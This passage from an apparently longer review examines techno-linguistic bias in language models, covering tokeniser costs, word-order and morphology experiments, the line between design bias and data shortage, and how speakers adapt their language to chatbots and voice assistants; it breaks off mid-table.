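Models often give worse answers in languages that need more tokens. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which tests models on the same questions in 43 languages, Claude used 2.71 times as many input tokens in Thai as in English. Its Thai answers cost 2.22 times as much and were 5.1 percentage points less accurate. This does not show that the tokeniser caused the errors, because a language that is rare in the tokeniser's sample is usually also rare in the model's training text.

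Experiments that change only the tokeniser give a better test. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, October 2026) analysed 159 models in nine languages. These included the 14 models by Altıntaş and colleagues, whose average scores differed by 3.4 to 8.0 percentage points within a language, so the tokeniser clearly matters. The paper then checked 27 existing measures of a tokeniser, including tokens per word and how often its cuts fall between meaningful parts of words. None of them consistently predicted the scores across languages, tasks and groups of models, and combining them did not help.

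*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) reports more optimistic results. Some of these measures had a rank correlation of up to 0.80 with how well models trained with different tokenisers predicted text, and the handling of digits and line breaks was related to scores on particular tasks. Both results can be true, because predicting text well is not the same as answering questions well. Both studies used small models, and Lopardo and colleagues' largest had about one billion parameters, not counting the table of tokens.

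A high token ratio is good evidence that a language costs more to process, but weak evidence that a model is less accurate in it. The 2023 definition of techno-linguistic bias concerns accuracy, so a higher bill alone would not meet it. The 2024 paper by Bella and colleagues also mentions lower efficiency, which describes both a higher bill and fitting less text within a token limit.

### Balancing the vocabulary

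The simplest remedy is to include more of a neglected language in the sample used to build the tokeniser. Serval built tokenisers with 50,000 tokens, each from 48 megabytes of English and French parliamentary texts, and varied the share of French. With no French in the sample, French needed about 1.82 times as many tokens as English, and with a quarter of the sample in French, 1.17 times as many. Raising the share to three quarters cut French tokens by only another 2.3 per cent and increased English tokens by 3.8 per cent. Because such small samples can be enough, a shortage of text is a weaker excuse for a poor tokeniser than for a poor model.

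A tokeniser's vocabulary has a fixed size, so improving it for one language can make it worse for others. Serval's larger French prototype used 11.5 per cent fewer tokens on French than Mistral's tokeniser, but 30 to 38 per cent more on Spanish and German and about twice as many on Chinese. Other researchers have changed the merging rule to favour the languages with the worst compression, but all the languages must still share a vocabulary of the same size.

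A larger vocabulary reduces the competition. Sarvam 105B's 262,000 tokens keep the ratio at 2.5 or lower in all 25 Indian combinations, including 1.81 for Santali. But the model has to store a separate list of numbers for each token. Among the 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers, the total ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters because of vocabulary size alone.

Existing models are harder to fix. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, and the French ratio fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. A model would also have to learn the new tokens before it could use them.

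### Cutting words at meaningful points

Some researchers would rather cut words into morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning, such as "dog" and "-s" in "dogs". A model could then reuse what it has learned about each part. Current tokenisers usually cut words in Indian languages at other points. Arimbur and colleagues found that no more than 35 per cent of the cuts tokenisers make inside Hindi and Marathi words fall between morphemes.

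The benefit is uncertain, since some of the studies that Lopardo and colleagues review found better models and others found no improvement. Correct cuts can also be hard to define. In Sanskrit, for example, *tat* and *api* merge into *tadapi*, and the final *t* of *tat* becomes *d*.

A model that learns where to cut text does not always cut it into morphemes either. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports on small models of this kind trained in 18 languages. With one method, a model split a Tamil word correctly early in training but later switched to a wrong split. That method is also too slow for large models. With a second method, the models learned long tokens that rarely matched morphemes in any language.

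### Reading bytes directly

A model can also read bytes directly instead of using a learned vocabulary. Languages then don't compete for places in the vocabulary, and in tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, such a model handled typing errors and unusual characters better than most. However, it has to process far more units, about five times as many for English, and languages still differ by their byte premiums. Relative to English, Santali would do much better than with GPT-4o's tokeniser, but Hindi would do worse, since its byte premium of 2.59 is higher than its token ratio of 1.57.

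Researchers have therefore tried to replace UTF-8. *MYTE* reassigns some byte codes to morphemes. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) switches to UTF-16, which stores most characters that take three bytes in UTF-8 in two. The switch barely helps languages whose characters already take one or two bytes. Russian saves 0.043 per cent and still needs about twice as many units per sentence as English.

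More compact text encodings produce better models in some languages but make little difference in others. For *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) trained small models in Chinese, Korean, Tamil and Georgian with 16 different encodings, using the same text for every model in a language. In Chinese and Korean, the more compact encodings led to significantly better models. In Tamil and Georgian, the results were about the same even when one encoding was seven or eight times as compact as another. A compact encoding would therefore make a Tamil model cheaper to run without making it better at the language. Jang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much meaning a single character carries, and they recommend choosing the encoding separately for each language.

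## Telling built-in bias from a shortage of data

Techno-linguistic bias refers only to the gaps between languages that come from a system's design. Bella and colleagues distinguish these gaps, which need a redesign, from those that more or better data could close. The two kinds can look alike in a system's output, so they recommend retraining systems on text balanced across languages to tell them apart.

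To test whether a shortage of data explains a performance gap between languages, a researcher can train on the same amount of text in each and see what gap remains. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent in English after training on 100 gigabytes of English text, and 60 per cent in Swahili after training on one gigabyte. The researcher then trains the same kind of model on one gigabyte of English. If its English score is also 60, the shortage accounts for the whole gap. If its score is 75, half the gap remains, which may be due to the model's design, poorer Swahili text or a harder Swahili test. The researcher has to cut the English text because another 99 gigabytes of Swahili may not exist.

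Lexical databases allow a cleaner version of the test. The coverage test described earlier scored the structure of each database and ignored its contents, which is like giving every language unlimited data. The databases built around English meanings still failed on words that English lacks. This method doesn't work on language models, because what they can represent depends on what they have learned.

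### What counts as the same amount of text

Texts with the same number of words in two languages don't necessarily have the same amount of content, because one Turkish word often expresses what takes several in English. Counting characters or tokens has similar problems. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux consider the number of sentences a less distorted measure, as long as a program can find where sentences end (*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, 2025).

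Researchers usually scale the amount of training text by the byte premium, the extra storage a language needs for the same content. Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language, uses this method. It covers up to 350 languages at four sizes, equivalent to 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of English. The smallest Burmese model, for example, was trained on 25 megabytes of raw text. The method equalises the amount of text but not its subject or quality, which still differ between languages.

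### Artificial languages that differ only in word order

Researchers can control for other differences between languages by inventing the languages themselves. White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, wrote a small grammar with six switches, each of which reverses the order of one kind of phrase. One switch puts the verb before or after its object, and another puts a relative clause before or after its noun. With English words, "cat that drinks milk" can become "milk drinks that cat". The six switches give 2⁶ = 64 languages.

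They generated 100,000 sentences of mostly made-up words and produced each one in all 64 languages, so the texts differed only in word order. They divided the sentences into ten sets and trained a transformer and an LSTM on each set. The transformer, the design behind almost all current large language models, can draw directly on any earlier word. The LSTM is an older design that reads one word at a time and carries forward a running memory. They then measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on new sentences. Perplexity is a fair measure here because every language has the same words.

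The LSTMs did about equally well in all 64 languages, but the transformers did considerably better in some than in others. Since the content was identical, the difference must come from how transformers learn, which is clear evidence of a built-in preference.

The transformers' results in White and Cotterell's experiment did not follow how common each word order is among human languages. The paper's introduction says the best results came on object–verb–subject languages (OVS), a very rare order, while its discussion says the transformers did similarly well on OVS and on subject–object–verb (SOV), the most common order. Later accounts disagree about which order the transformers favoured. The four researchers who coined "techno-linguistic bias" cited the experiment in 2024 as showing a preference for verb–subject–object order (VSO), as in Irish, and weaker results for SOV, as in Japanese,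 and subject–verb–object (SVO), as in English. But White and Cotterell did not test VSO, which their switches could not produce.

El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, added the missing orders, including VSO, in a set of 96 artificial languages. They trained models on sentences of three to eight words and tested them on longer ones as well. On short sentences, the LSTMs again seemed to handle all six basic orders about equally well, with average perplexities between 38.4 and 39.1. On sentences of 11 to 20 words, the average was 131.9 for SOV and 207.5 for verb–object–subject languages. LSTMs therefore have a built-in bias too, but a test on short sentences does not detect it.

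On the longer sentences, LSTMs and a simpler kind of network that also reads word by word did better in languages with common word orders. Transformers clearly did so only on short sentences. Whether an architecture appears to favour some languages therefore depends on the test as well as the architecture.

### The same architecture on real languages

Artificial languages have no meaning, so results from them may not apply to real ones. Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, tested transformers of the same general design on both artificial and real languages. They built 192 artificial languages by combining all six basic word orders with 32 arrangements of smaller phrases, and trained ten models on each, using different data each time.

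The transformers did better when modifiers came before the words they modify, as they usually do in Japanese. The position of relative clauses mattered most. All 16 arrangements with the clause before the noun were easier than any of the 16 with the clause after it, although about four times as many real languages put the clause after the noun as before it.

The ranking of the basic word orders was less stable. With five megabytes of text, SOV was the easiest and VSO the hardest. With ten megabytes, the three orders that put the verb before the subject were the easiest, and SVO was the hardest.

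For real languages, Arzt and colleagues used the Goldfish models of 68 languages that had all four sizes. They tested the models on translations of the same sentences. Ordinary perplexity is not comparable between tokenisers, so they instead divided the number of bits a model needs to encode the text by the number of characters in the English version, which gives every language the same denominator. The table gives the median for each word order, and lower is better.

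| Usual word order | Languages | 5 MB | 10 MB | 100 MB | 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb–object | 32 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
| Subject–object–verb | 22 | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| Verb–subject–object | 3 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 1.64 | 1.42 |
| No dominant order | 11 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

With little text, SVO and SOV languages scored the same. With one gigabyte, SOV languages needed about 10 per cent more bits. The effect size at one gigabyte (a Cliff's delta of −0.76) means that a randomly chosen SVO language would score better than a randomly chosen SOV language about 88 per cent of the time.

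The result of the equal-content experiment therefore depends on how much content each language gets. If a researcher could find only five megabytes in the smallest language and cut the others to match, they would conclude that word order makes no difference.

The transformers did best on Japanese-like arrangements in artificial languages and on English-like ones in real languages. Arzt and colleagues conclude that the word-order preferences of models in practice come from data. The reversal shows at least that the preference found in artificial languages, if it operates in real ones, is too weak to determine which word order models handle best there. Made-up words also lack the clues that real words give about each other, such as "drink" helping to predict "milk".

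The reversal alone does not prove that data is the cause, because these models had equal amounts of text. Arzt and colleagues suggest that the text differs in quality, because SVO languages tend to have more resources, and better-resourced languages tend to have cleaner and more varied text. In support of this, Indonesian had the best score among SVO languages at the two smallest sizes, but English had the best score at the larger ones, where cleaner text would help more.

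They could not measure data quality directly, so they used each language's general level of resources and the share of its text that came from web crawls as stand-ins. After adjusting for these and for the complexity of word forms, the growth of the gap was 0.038 instead of 0.049, so more than three quarters of it remained. Writing systems may explain part of the rest, since 71 per cent of the SOV languages in the test collection use non-alphabetic scripts, against 19 per cent of the SVO languages. Among alphabetic languages only, the gap at one gigabyte was 0.057, compared with 0.13 in the full sample, but only seven of these languages were SOV.

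The strongest evidence that a shortage of data explains the gap comes from multilingual models, whose developers trained them on very unequal amounts of text in different languages. In the largest version of mGPT that Arzt and colleagues tested, SVO languages did better than SOV languages, scoring 1.44 against 1.68 (lower is better). In the largest version of BLOOM, SVO languages did worse, scoring 2.81 against 1.82. BLOOM's SVO group consists mostly of Niger-Congo languages from Africa, which had a median of 1.7 megabytes of training text, compared with 3.7 gigabytes for all the other languages. English-like word order did not help languages with so little text.

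### The risk of uniform word order

Many languages allow several word orders. Modern Standard Arabic alternates between VSO and SVO, and Russian speakers can reorder words to change the emphasis. Arzt and colleagues warn of "silent typological homogenisation", a gradual loss of this variety as people use models that handle the dominant order best. They present this as a hypothesis and claim only to have found a precondition for it.

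Evidence is missing for several steps between the precondition and the loss. The experiments compared languages with each other, so they do not show that a model writing Arabic would choose SVO over VSO more often than an Arabic speaker would. A Goldfish model learns from only one language, so it has no English patterns to carry over. Multilingual models could carry them over, but nobody can tell from prediction scores whether they do. Arzt and colleagues say that studying what models write would give more direct evidence. Their test sentences were also formal written text, and speech varies word order much more. Even if models did write in a narrower range of word orders, readers would still have to adopt the habit before the language changed.

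### Languages with complex word forms

Turkish builds words by adding one ending after another. In *arabaları* ("the cars", as the object of a verb), *araba* means "car", *-lar* marks the plural and *-ı* marks the object. Linguists call such languages agglutinative. In fusional languages, one ending carries several meanings, just as the *-s* in "walks" marks person, number and tense. Many languages are somewhere in between.

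Language models tend to do worse in agglutinative languages. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) confirmed this with 1,989 small monolingual models covering 252 languages. The models were trained on matching numbers of tokens, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for model size and language family. Taken alone, these results would suggest a bias against complex word forms.

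Arnett and Bergen then tested three explanations. They found no evidence that tokenisers split agglutinative words in worse places, but some evidence that the tokenisers were less efficient in other ways. The gap shrank most when they compared Goldfish models, which were trained on equal amounts of content instead of equal numbers of tokens. They conclude that differences in the amount of data explain the gap, and that the way a language builds words does not make it harder for a model. Evidence from human learners is consistent with this. Children often master regular systems of endings early, and adults show no differences in how well they have acquired languages of different types.

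Poelman and colleagues consider the evidence weaker than this. In the comparison of Goldfish models, the remaining gap had a p-value of 7.7 per cent, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. Narrowly missing the usual 5 per cent threshold does not show that the gap is zero. Poelman and colleagues also object to comparing perplexities between models that have different tokenisers and test texts.

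Poelman and colleagues' other main objection is that Arnett and Bergen checked only whether tokenisers cut words at the boundary between the stem and its endings. They also checked the boundaries between endings, which matter more in agglutinative languages, where words have more endings. In Hungarian words with at least three parts, the tokeniser made a cut at 71 per cent of the boundaries between stem and ending but at only 44 per cent of those between endings. In Finnish the figures were 37 and 20 per cent. Bad cuts could therefore still contribute to the gap, though neither team has shown how much harm they do.

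The ideal experiment would train and test models on the same texts in many languages and compare the languages individually. Poelman and colleagues describe this experiment but did not attempt it, because it would be very large and existing collections of parallel text are small. The evidence so far supports the conclusion that unequal content explains much, and possibly all, of the disadvantage of agglutinative languages.

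Much of this inequality comes from measuring each language's share of training text in tokens. A developer can correct it by measuring the shares by content instead, if the extra text this requires exists.

### Intrinsic difficulty, design and data

In January 2026, Shani and colleagues reviewed this and many similar studies. They found that the gaps often shrink when researchers equalise how much content a system sees in each language and how it splits and stores text. Complex word forms have a much weaker effect with these controls, and word order alone does not reliably predict how well a model does.

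Shani and colleagues ask whether some languages are intrinsically harder for models, and they attribute most gaps to "design choices". This conclusion is not evidence of techno-linguistic bias, because they count the allocation of training data as a design choice. Bella and colleagues treat differences in the amount of data as separate from techno-linguistic bias. If a gap disappears when every language gets the same content, Shani and colleagues can count it as the result of a design choice, while Bella and colleagues would count it as a data problem.

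One mechanism in the survey fits the narrower sense of design. When many languages share one model, its capacity is divided among them, and performance in each can fall as developers add languages. It falls most in languages with little text or unusual structures. Adding related languages can improve performance in a small language, but sometimes reduces it in a large one. Some developers limit these losses by reserving part of the model for each language or group of languages, which changes the model's structure and needs no new text.

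Shani and colleagues caution that most of their evidence comes from existing models and standard tests, which under-represent languages with very little text. Such languages may have inconsistent spelling or no written standard, so the finding that gaps shrink may not apply to the languages with the largest gaps.

### Whether needing so much text is itself a fault

A critic of the distinction could say that the need for huge amounts of text is itself a design choice. A method that works well only with billions of words works badly for most languages even though it is the same for all of them, just as a staircase is the same for everyone but keeps wheelchair users out.

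Helm and colleagues, who coined the term, are not consistent on this point. In 2023, they wrote that the bias is "not primarily concerned with the scarcity of data itself", and took their examples only from lexical databases and machine translation. The 2024 journal version adds language models. It excludes differences in the amount of training text, yet its first examples of the bias are the poor results that small languages get because neural models depend on large amounts of text. That passage could be read as background to the later examples about word order and tokenisers, but taken literally, it includes the data shortage that the definition excludes.

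To tell built-in bias from a shortage of data, researchers can compare different designs trained on the same text. If another feasible design learns much more Swahili from the same gigabyte and does as well in English, the problem is the original design, which makes poor use of the text. If no known design does better, a shortage of data is the better explanation. Dependence on data should not itself count as built-in bias, because every system that learns from examples needs enough of them, and almost every gap would then qualify.

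Researchers have tried this test on tokenisers, with mixed results. Some studies surveyed by Shani and colleagues narrowed the gaps by splitting words into meaningful parts. The more compact encodings described in the previous section helped in some languages but not in others.

Another objection is that equal data is unattainable for most languages, so a gap that more data could close in theory may be permanent in practice. Translation is an obvious way to supply the missing text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) tested models trained on English text translated from other languages, and none matched a model trained on text originally written in English. Their perplexity on English web pages was 8.84 points worse with 100 megabytes of training text and 5.71 points worse with one gigabyte. On test sentences from news articles, the gap fell below one point at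 the larger size. Translated text helps, but it does not fully replace original text, even in a language as well served as English.

This objection is right that if a language with 50,000 speakers will never have a gigabyte of text, only better design could close the gap, even where a shortage of data caused it. But that doesn't mean the existing design caused the gap. Bella and colleagues define the two kinds of gap by their remedies, which works only when each gap has a single remedy that someone can apply.

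### Sorting the failures

Together, the two experiments give a rough way to classify the failures in the earlier sections. The table sorts them by whether more ordinary text would remove them and whether a different design would.

| Failure | More text | Different design | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-based databases merge words for raw and cooked rice | No, since every new word links to "rice" | Yes, by adding meanings from any language | Built-in |
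| Translation through English loses a cousin's sex | No, if English remains the middle step | Yes, by translating directly | Built-in |
| Hindi text takes more bytes than English | No | Partly, with another encoding | Built-in, but affects cost more than accuracy |
| Small dictionaries in the Universal Knowledge Core lack most words | Yes | Not needed | Data-driven |
| Older language models answer poorly in Swahili | Probably | Possibly | Mainly data-driven |
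| Models predict SOV languages less well | Only if the text is also better | Unknown | Probably data-driven |
| Odia text splits into many tokens | Yes, if it goes into the tokeniser's sample | Yes, with a larger or separate vocabulary | Mixed |
| Models do worse in languages with complex word forms | Mostly | Possibly, with better cuts | Mixed |
| A translator turns a younger brother into an elder one | Unlikely | Possibly | Mixed |

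Bella and colleagues support the Swahili entry themselves, since they say that their published bias values for language models depend largely on training data.

Two of the entries are open to dispute. Developers began translating between French and Italian through English partly because they had few direct examples, so the design stems partly from a shortage of data. But the loss of the cousin's sex is still built in, because new French–Italian text would help only if developers used it to build a direct translator, which would be a redesign.

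The "brother" error is harder to classify as built-in bias or a shortage of data. If the translator chose *bátyám* ("my elder brother") because it is the more frequent word, a larger sample of Hungarian would not help, since it would contain the words for elder and younger brother in roughly the same proportions. A redesign may not be necessary either, because a system that made better use of "three years younger" could choose the right word without special provision for lexical gaps. The large differences between general-purpose language models in the tests with greetings and invitations fit this view.

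A translator's developers could retrain it on extra sentences in which the context reveals a brother's age, and separately connect it to a database that marks the missing word. Comparing the errors each change removed would show how much of the failure came from the training examples and how much from the system.

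## How speakers change their language to suit the system

The 2023 definition of techno-linguistic bias includes the claim that inaccurate technology forces speakers of worse-served languages to adapt. Test scores cannot confirm this.

Speakers are forced to change their language only if the system's poor accuracy, or their expectation of it, causes the change. Carrying on without the change must also be difficult, for example because commands keep failing or there is no other tool. A Hungarian who writes to a chatbot in English to practise English has adapted but was not forced to, because accuracy played no part in the choice.

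Some speakers switch to another language. Others keep their language but simplify their wording, use the standard variety, or change their spelling, script or pronunciation. People may also accept text from a system that differs in meaning from what they would have written.

### Arabic in Latin letters

The clearest case of forced adaptation began before language models, when many mobile phones and chat programs of the 1990s and early 2000s could not display or type Arabic letters. People spelled Arabic in Latin letters instead and used numerals for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, often choosing a numeral that looked like the Arabic letter. In *mar7aba* ("hello", مرحبا), the 7 stands for ح, a strong *h* made in the throat. A 3 stands for ع, which looks like a 3 facing the other way. This spelling is often called Arabizi, a blend of the Arabic words for "Arabic" and "English".

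Some phones could not send Arabic letters, whatever their users' habits or preferences, so the device clearly caused people to write Arabic in Latin letters. The alternatives were to write in English or French, which many people knew less well, or not to write at all. Arabic script also cost more on phones that could send it, because a standard text message holds 160 characters of the basic Latin alphabet but only 70 if any of them is Arabic. A message of 100 characters therefore took one text in Latin letters and two in Arabic.

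Many people went on writing this way after Arabic keyboards became standard, because they were used to it or liked its informal tone. The old limit explains how the practice began, but not why a student in Cairo would use it today. People who use English with chatbots may also be keeping a habit they formed when chatbots worked much worse in other languages.

### Using English with chatbots

In the largest study of the languages people use with chatbots, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users in 227 countries had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. For each country, they compared the share of users who wrote mostly in English with the estimated share of the population that knows English. The share of users writing mostly in English was generally lower than the share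 of the population that knows it in Europe and the Americas, and higher in Africa, Asia and Oceania.

People also used a language more when models were better at it. Daepp and Slaughter compared how often each language appeared in the conversations with the average score of 15 models on a multilingual exam. Languages that scored below about 65 were rare. Even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English, and African languages, which averaged 41, were almost absent. Above 65, use generally rose with accuracy.

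Forced adaptation would produce this pattern, but Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim, and their data suggest another explanation. Schoolwork was the main use for most users in two thirds of the countries, and it was more common in poorer ones. Where schools teach in English, students would type their assignments in English however well the chatbot handled their first language. When people seldom write a language online, models also have little text to learn from and speakers get little practice typing it, so low accuracy and low use may have the same cause.

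Early adopters are probably better educated than other people in their country and more likely to know English, which would exaggerate the gap. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same should be true in Europe, where the gap ran in the opposite direction.

In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, most participants whose main language was Hindi said they used AI in English, while Spanish speakers used Spanish. Models have generally done better in Spanish than in Hindi, which may explain the difference. But the strongest model in Anthropic's published figures did almost as well in Hindi as in English, so Hindi speakers who use the best models now gain little on exam questions by switching to English. They may gain more on tasks for AI agents, where Hindi was among the languages in which performance fell most. Education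 may also play a part, since English is the main language of Indian higher education, whereas most students in Spain or Mexico can study in Spanish.

Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, combined a survey with observation in a study of 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a Creole language called Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba). Papiamentu has roughly 250,000 to 350,000 speakers and few digital resources. Most of the students preferred Papiamentu with family (74 per cent) and friends (83 per cent), and 60 per cent named Dutch for university. For AI, 67 per cent named English, which did not come first in any other setting.

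Before answering these questions, each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university and one about local food and culture. The researchers told the students they could use any language, but English was the most common in both. Bush and colleagues suggest that the students may have expected the chatbot to handle Papiamentu badly, but the study did not ask them about this. The chatbot also always opened in English, and people tend to reply in the language used to address them.

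Between 89 and 97 per cent of the students' language switches came after the chatbot asked an ordinary new question, and few followed an error such as a misunderstanding or a reply in the wrong language. The share is this high partly because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to end every turn with a question. The figures also cannot show why students began in English, which may have been because of errors they had met before the study.

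The topic may have mattered too, at least for some students. Among the 18 who talked to GPT-5.5, the share of messages in Papiamentu or Spanish rose from 2.8 per cent in the conversation about university to 22.4 per cent in the one about food and culture. They used the same model both times, so its accuracy is unlikely to explain the change. The conversation about food always came second, though, so some students may have been more relaxed by then. Among the 24 who talked to Llama 4 Maverick, the share stayed at about 24 per cent.

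Research by Choi and colleagues, as summarised by Bush and colleagues, gives the most direct support for the link with accuracy. Multilingual users avoided languages that they did not expect a conversational agent to understand, and they changed how they spoke after failed attempts. Because the users avoided these languages in expectation of failure, a system may continue to lose speakers who remember its earlier failures even after it improves.

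Other people choose English freely. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 95 per cent of chatbot users wrote in Italian and 52 per cent also used English. English use was 56.5 per cent among graduates and 38.2 per cent among other users. Some respondents considered answers to English questions more reliable, especially for generating images. Others used English because it offered better technical information, because they needed the result in English, or because they wanted to practise. Only the first reason clearly concerns accuracy, and people who use both languages can easily go back to Italian.

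Prestige may also matter. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022) reviews some studies that found people spoke English to voice assistants for practice or to present themselves as upwardly mobile. Interviews in *Multilingualism and AI* (Schneider, 2022) confirmed that English dominates when multilingual people use voice assistants in private. People have less reason to impress others in private, although they may still value English for themselves.

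Many people do not switch to English at all. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that only 60.7 per cent of ChatGPT conversations from Australia were in English, although English is the language of most Australian institutions. The rest were in other languages, including Persian, Chinese, Russian, French and Yoruba. The figure is a share of conversations and does not show how many of the English ones came from people with another first language.

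None of these studies varied the chatbot's accuracy, which a test of the causal claim would require. An experiment could randomly assign Papiamentu speakers to a chatbot that writes the language well or one that writes it badly, and count how many switch to English. Daepp and Slaughter propose using the release of improved models as a natural experiment. If Swahili speakers began writing in Swahili soon after a release that improved the model's Swahili, while speakers of languages in which the model had not improved kept using English, accuracy would be the likely reason.

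### The effort of using a second language

Switching to a second language takes effort, which matters for whether people would choose it freely. Wu, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Workload and Language Production in Non-Native Speaker IPA Interaction*, asked 32 people to do 12 everyday tasks in English with Google Assistant, such as setting an alarm or checking the weather. Half were native English speakers, and half were native Mandarin speakers who rated their English as moderate. Pictures showed the tasks so that participants had to find their own words. On a mental workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 120, the Mandarin speakers averaged 42 and the English speakers 27.

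The comparison suggests that people who switch to English because the assistant handles their language badly get better recognition but have to make more effort. It is between two groups of people, so it does not measure how much effort the Mandarin speakers would have saved by speaking Mandarin.

### Rewording for a voice assistant or a translator

Wu and colleagues also expected the Mandarin speakers to need more commands and use fewer words, and thought the two groups might differ in how much they reworded commands after errors. They found no significant difference in any of these. The Mandarin speakers averaged 2.1 commands per task and 7.4 words per command, compared with 2.3 and 8.3 for the English speakers. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the idea that less fluent speakers reword much more.

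*See what I'm saying?* (Wu, Rough and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews held after similar sessions, apparently with the same people, in which both groups said they adapted. The English speakers kept their commands short and clear because they thought the assistant was limited. The Mandarin speakers worried more about their own pronunciation and vocabulary. One did not know the word "volume" and tried "voice" or "sound" instead. Another needed time to think and had to start again when the assistant stopped listening. Almost everyone rewords commands, so rewording is not a sign that a system serves someone badly. Evidence of bias would have to show that speakers of some languages need to reword more, and that the cause is the system rather than their fluency.

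People also reword text before they put it through a translation program, a practice that translators call pre-editing. They split long sentences, replace idioms and add words that the original leaves implicit. Japanese writers, for example, often omit the subject of a sentence, but English usually requires one. A writer who adds the subject so that the English comes out right is changing the Japanese to fit English grammar.

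People also pre-edit texts in well-supported languages. In the 1990s the American machinery maker Caterpillar had its technical writers use a restricted form of English so that a program could translate its manuals more reliably. The company chose to do this because it saved work later. Researchers usually test whether pre-editing improves translations, not how many ordinary users feel they have to do it. To connect pre-editing with techno-linguistic bias, they would need to compare how much rewriting different languages require for translations of the same quality, and how often users rewrite when they cannot read the translation and so cannot tell whether rewriting is necessary.

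### Changing accent and dialect for voice technology

Speech recognisers make more errors with African American speakers than with white Americans, so several studies have examined how African Americans respond. African American English is a variety of English, and the 2024 conference definition covers dialects as well as languages.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users of voice technology to record their experiences over two weeks. Twenty-eight said they had changed the way they talked to get better results. One spoke clearly and avoided slang, and another noticed she got different results when she did not use her dialect. Twenty felt bothered by having to change, and 16 felt frustrated.

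The figure of 28 out of 30 is not an estimate for African Americans in general, because Mengesha and colleagues selected only people from a larger screening survey who had experienced errors and believed that the way they spoke was the reason. Even in this group, nine of 28 disagreed that they had to change their speech because the technology does not understand people from their racial group, while 15 agreed. The study had no white participants for comparison.

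Harrington and colleagues reported a similar experience among 30 Black older adults in lower-income areas who used a Google Home speaker to ask about health. Participants felt they had to code-switch, in this case from their dialect to more standard English. A failed question about health may matter more than a failed request for music, so not adapting could have serious consequences. But this evidence is also self-reported.

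In *African American English speakers’ pitch variation and rate adjustments*, Cohn and Mengesha (2024) report an experiment comparing how people speak when they imagine talking to a voice assistant, to someone close to them and to a stranger. The participants were 19 Black or African American adults who had all had trouble with voice technology, according to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024). They asked the same questions each time, but spoke more slowly and with less variation in pitch to the imagined assistant.

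The speakers and the questions were the same, so the imagined listener must have caused this difference. But the frequency of recognition errors that participants reported did not explain how much they adjusted. If errors caused the adjustments, people who experienced more errors would probably adjust more. The result counts against the idea that speakers adapt in proportion to how badly the system works, but not conclusively, because the sample was small, everyone in it had experienced errors, and people may not remember accurately how many.

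People in general speak differently to devices. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, both age groups spoke in longer, higher-pitched utterances to a smart speaker than to a person. In an earlier experiment reviewed by Wu and colleagues, people used more American words with a system that had an American accent than with one that had an Irish accent. Speakers seem to adjust to what they believe about a device, as they do with other people, so some of the change in the studies of African American speakers would probably occur even if the system recognised speech perfectly.

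Experiments show that errors can change how people speak. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a 2019 experiment found that people lengthened their vowels when they repeated something that Apple's assistant Siri had misheard. But lengthening vowels does not mean abandoning a dialect, and Mengesha and colleagues leave open whether African American speakers change features of their dialect or just speak more carefully. The evidence that errors push people towards the standard variety is self-reported.

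Errors can also affect how people feel. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) describes an experiment by Wenzel and colleagues with 108 participants. When a voice assistant made many errors, Black participants reported lower self-esteem and a less positive mood, but white participants did not. This supports the claim that inaccurate systems harm some speakers more than others, even if those speakers never change how they talk.

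### Accepting what a system suggests

Writing assistants can change what people write even when their suggestions contain no errors. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone or with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words at a time as they typed. Participants could press Tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing to dismiss it.

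| Measure | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Average share of suggestions accepted per text | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Texts in which the writer altered an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

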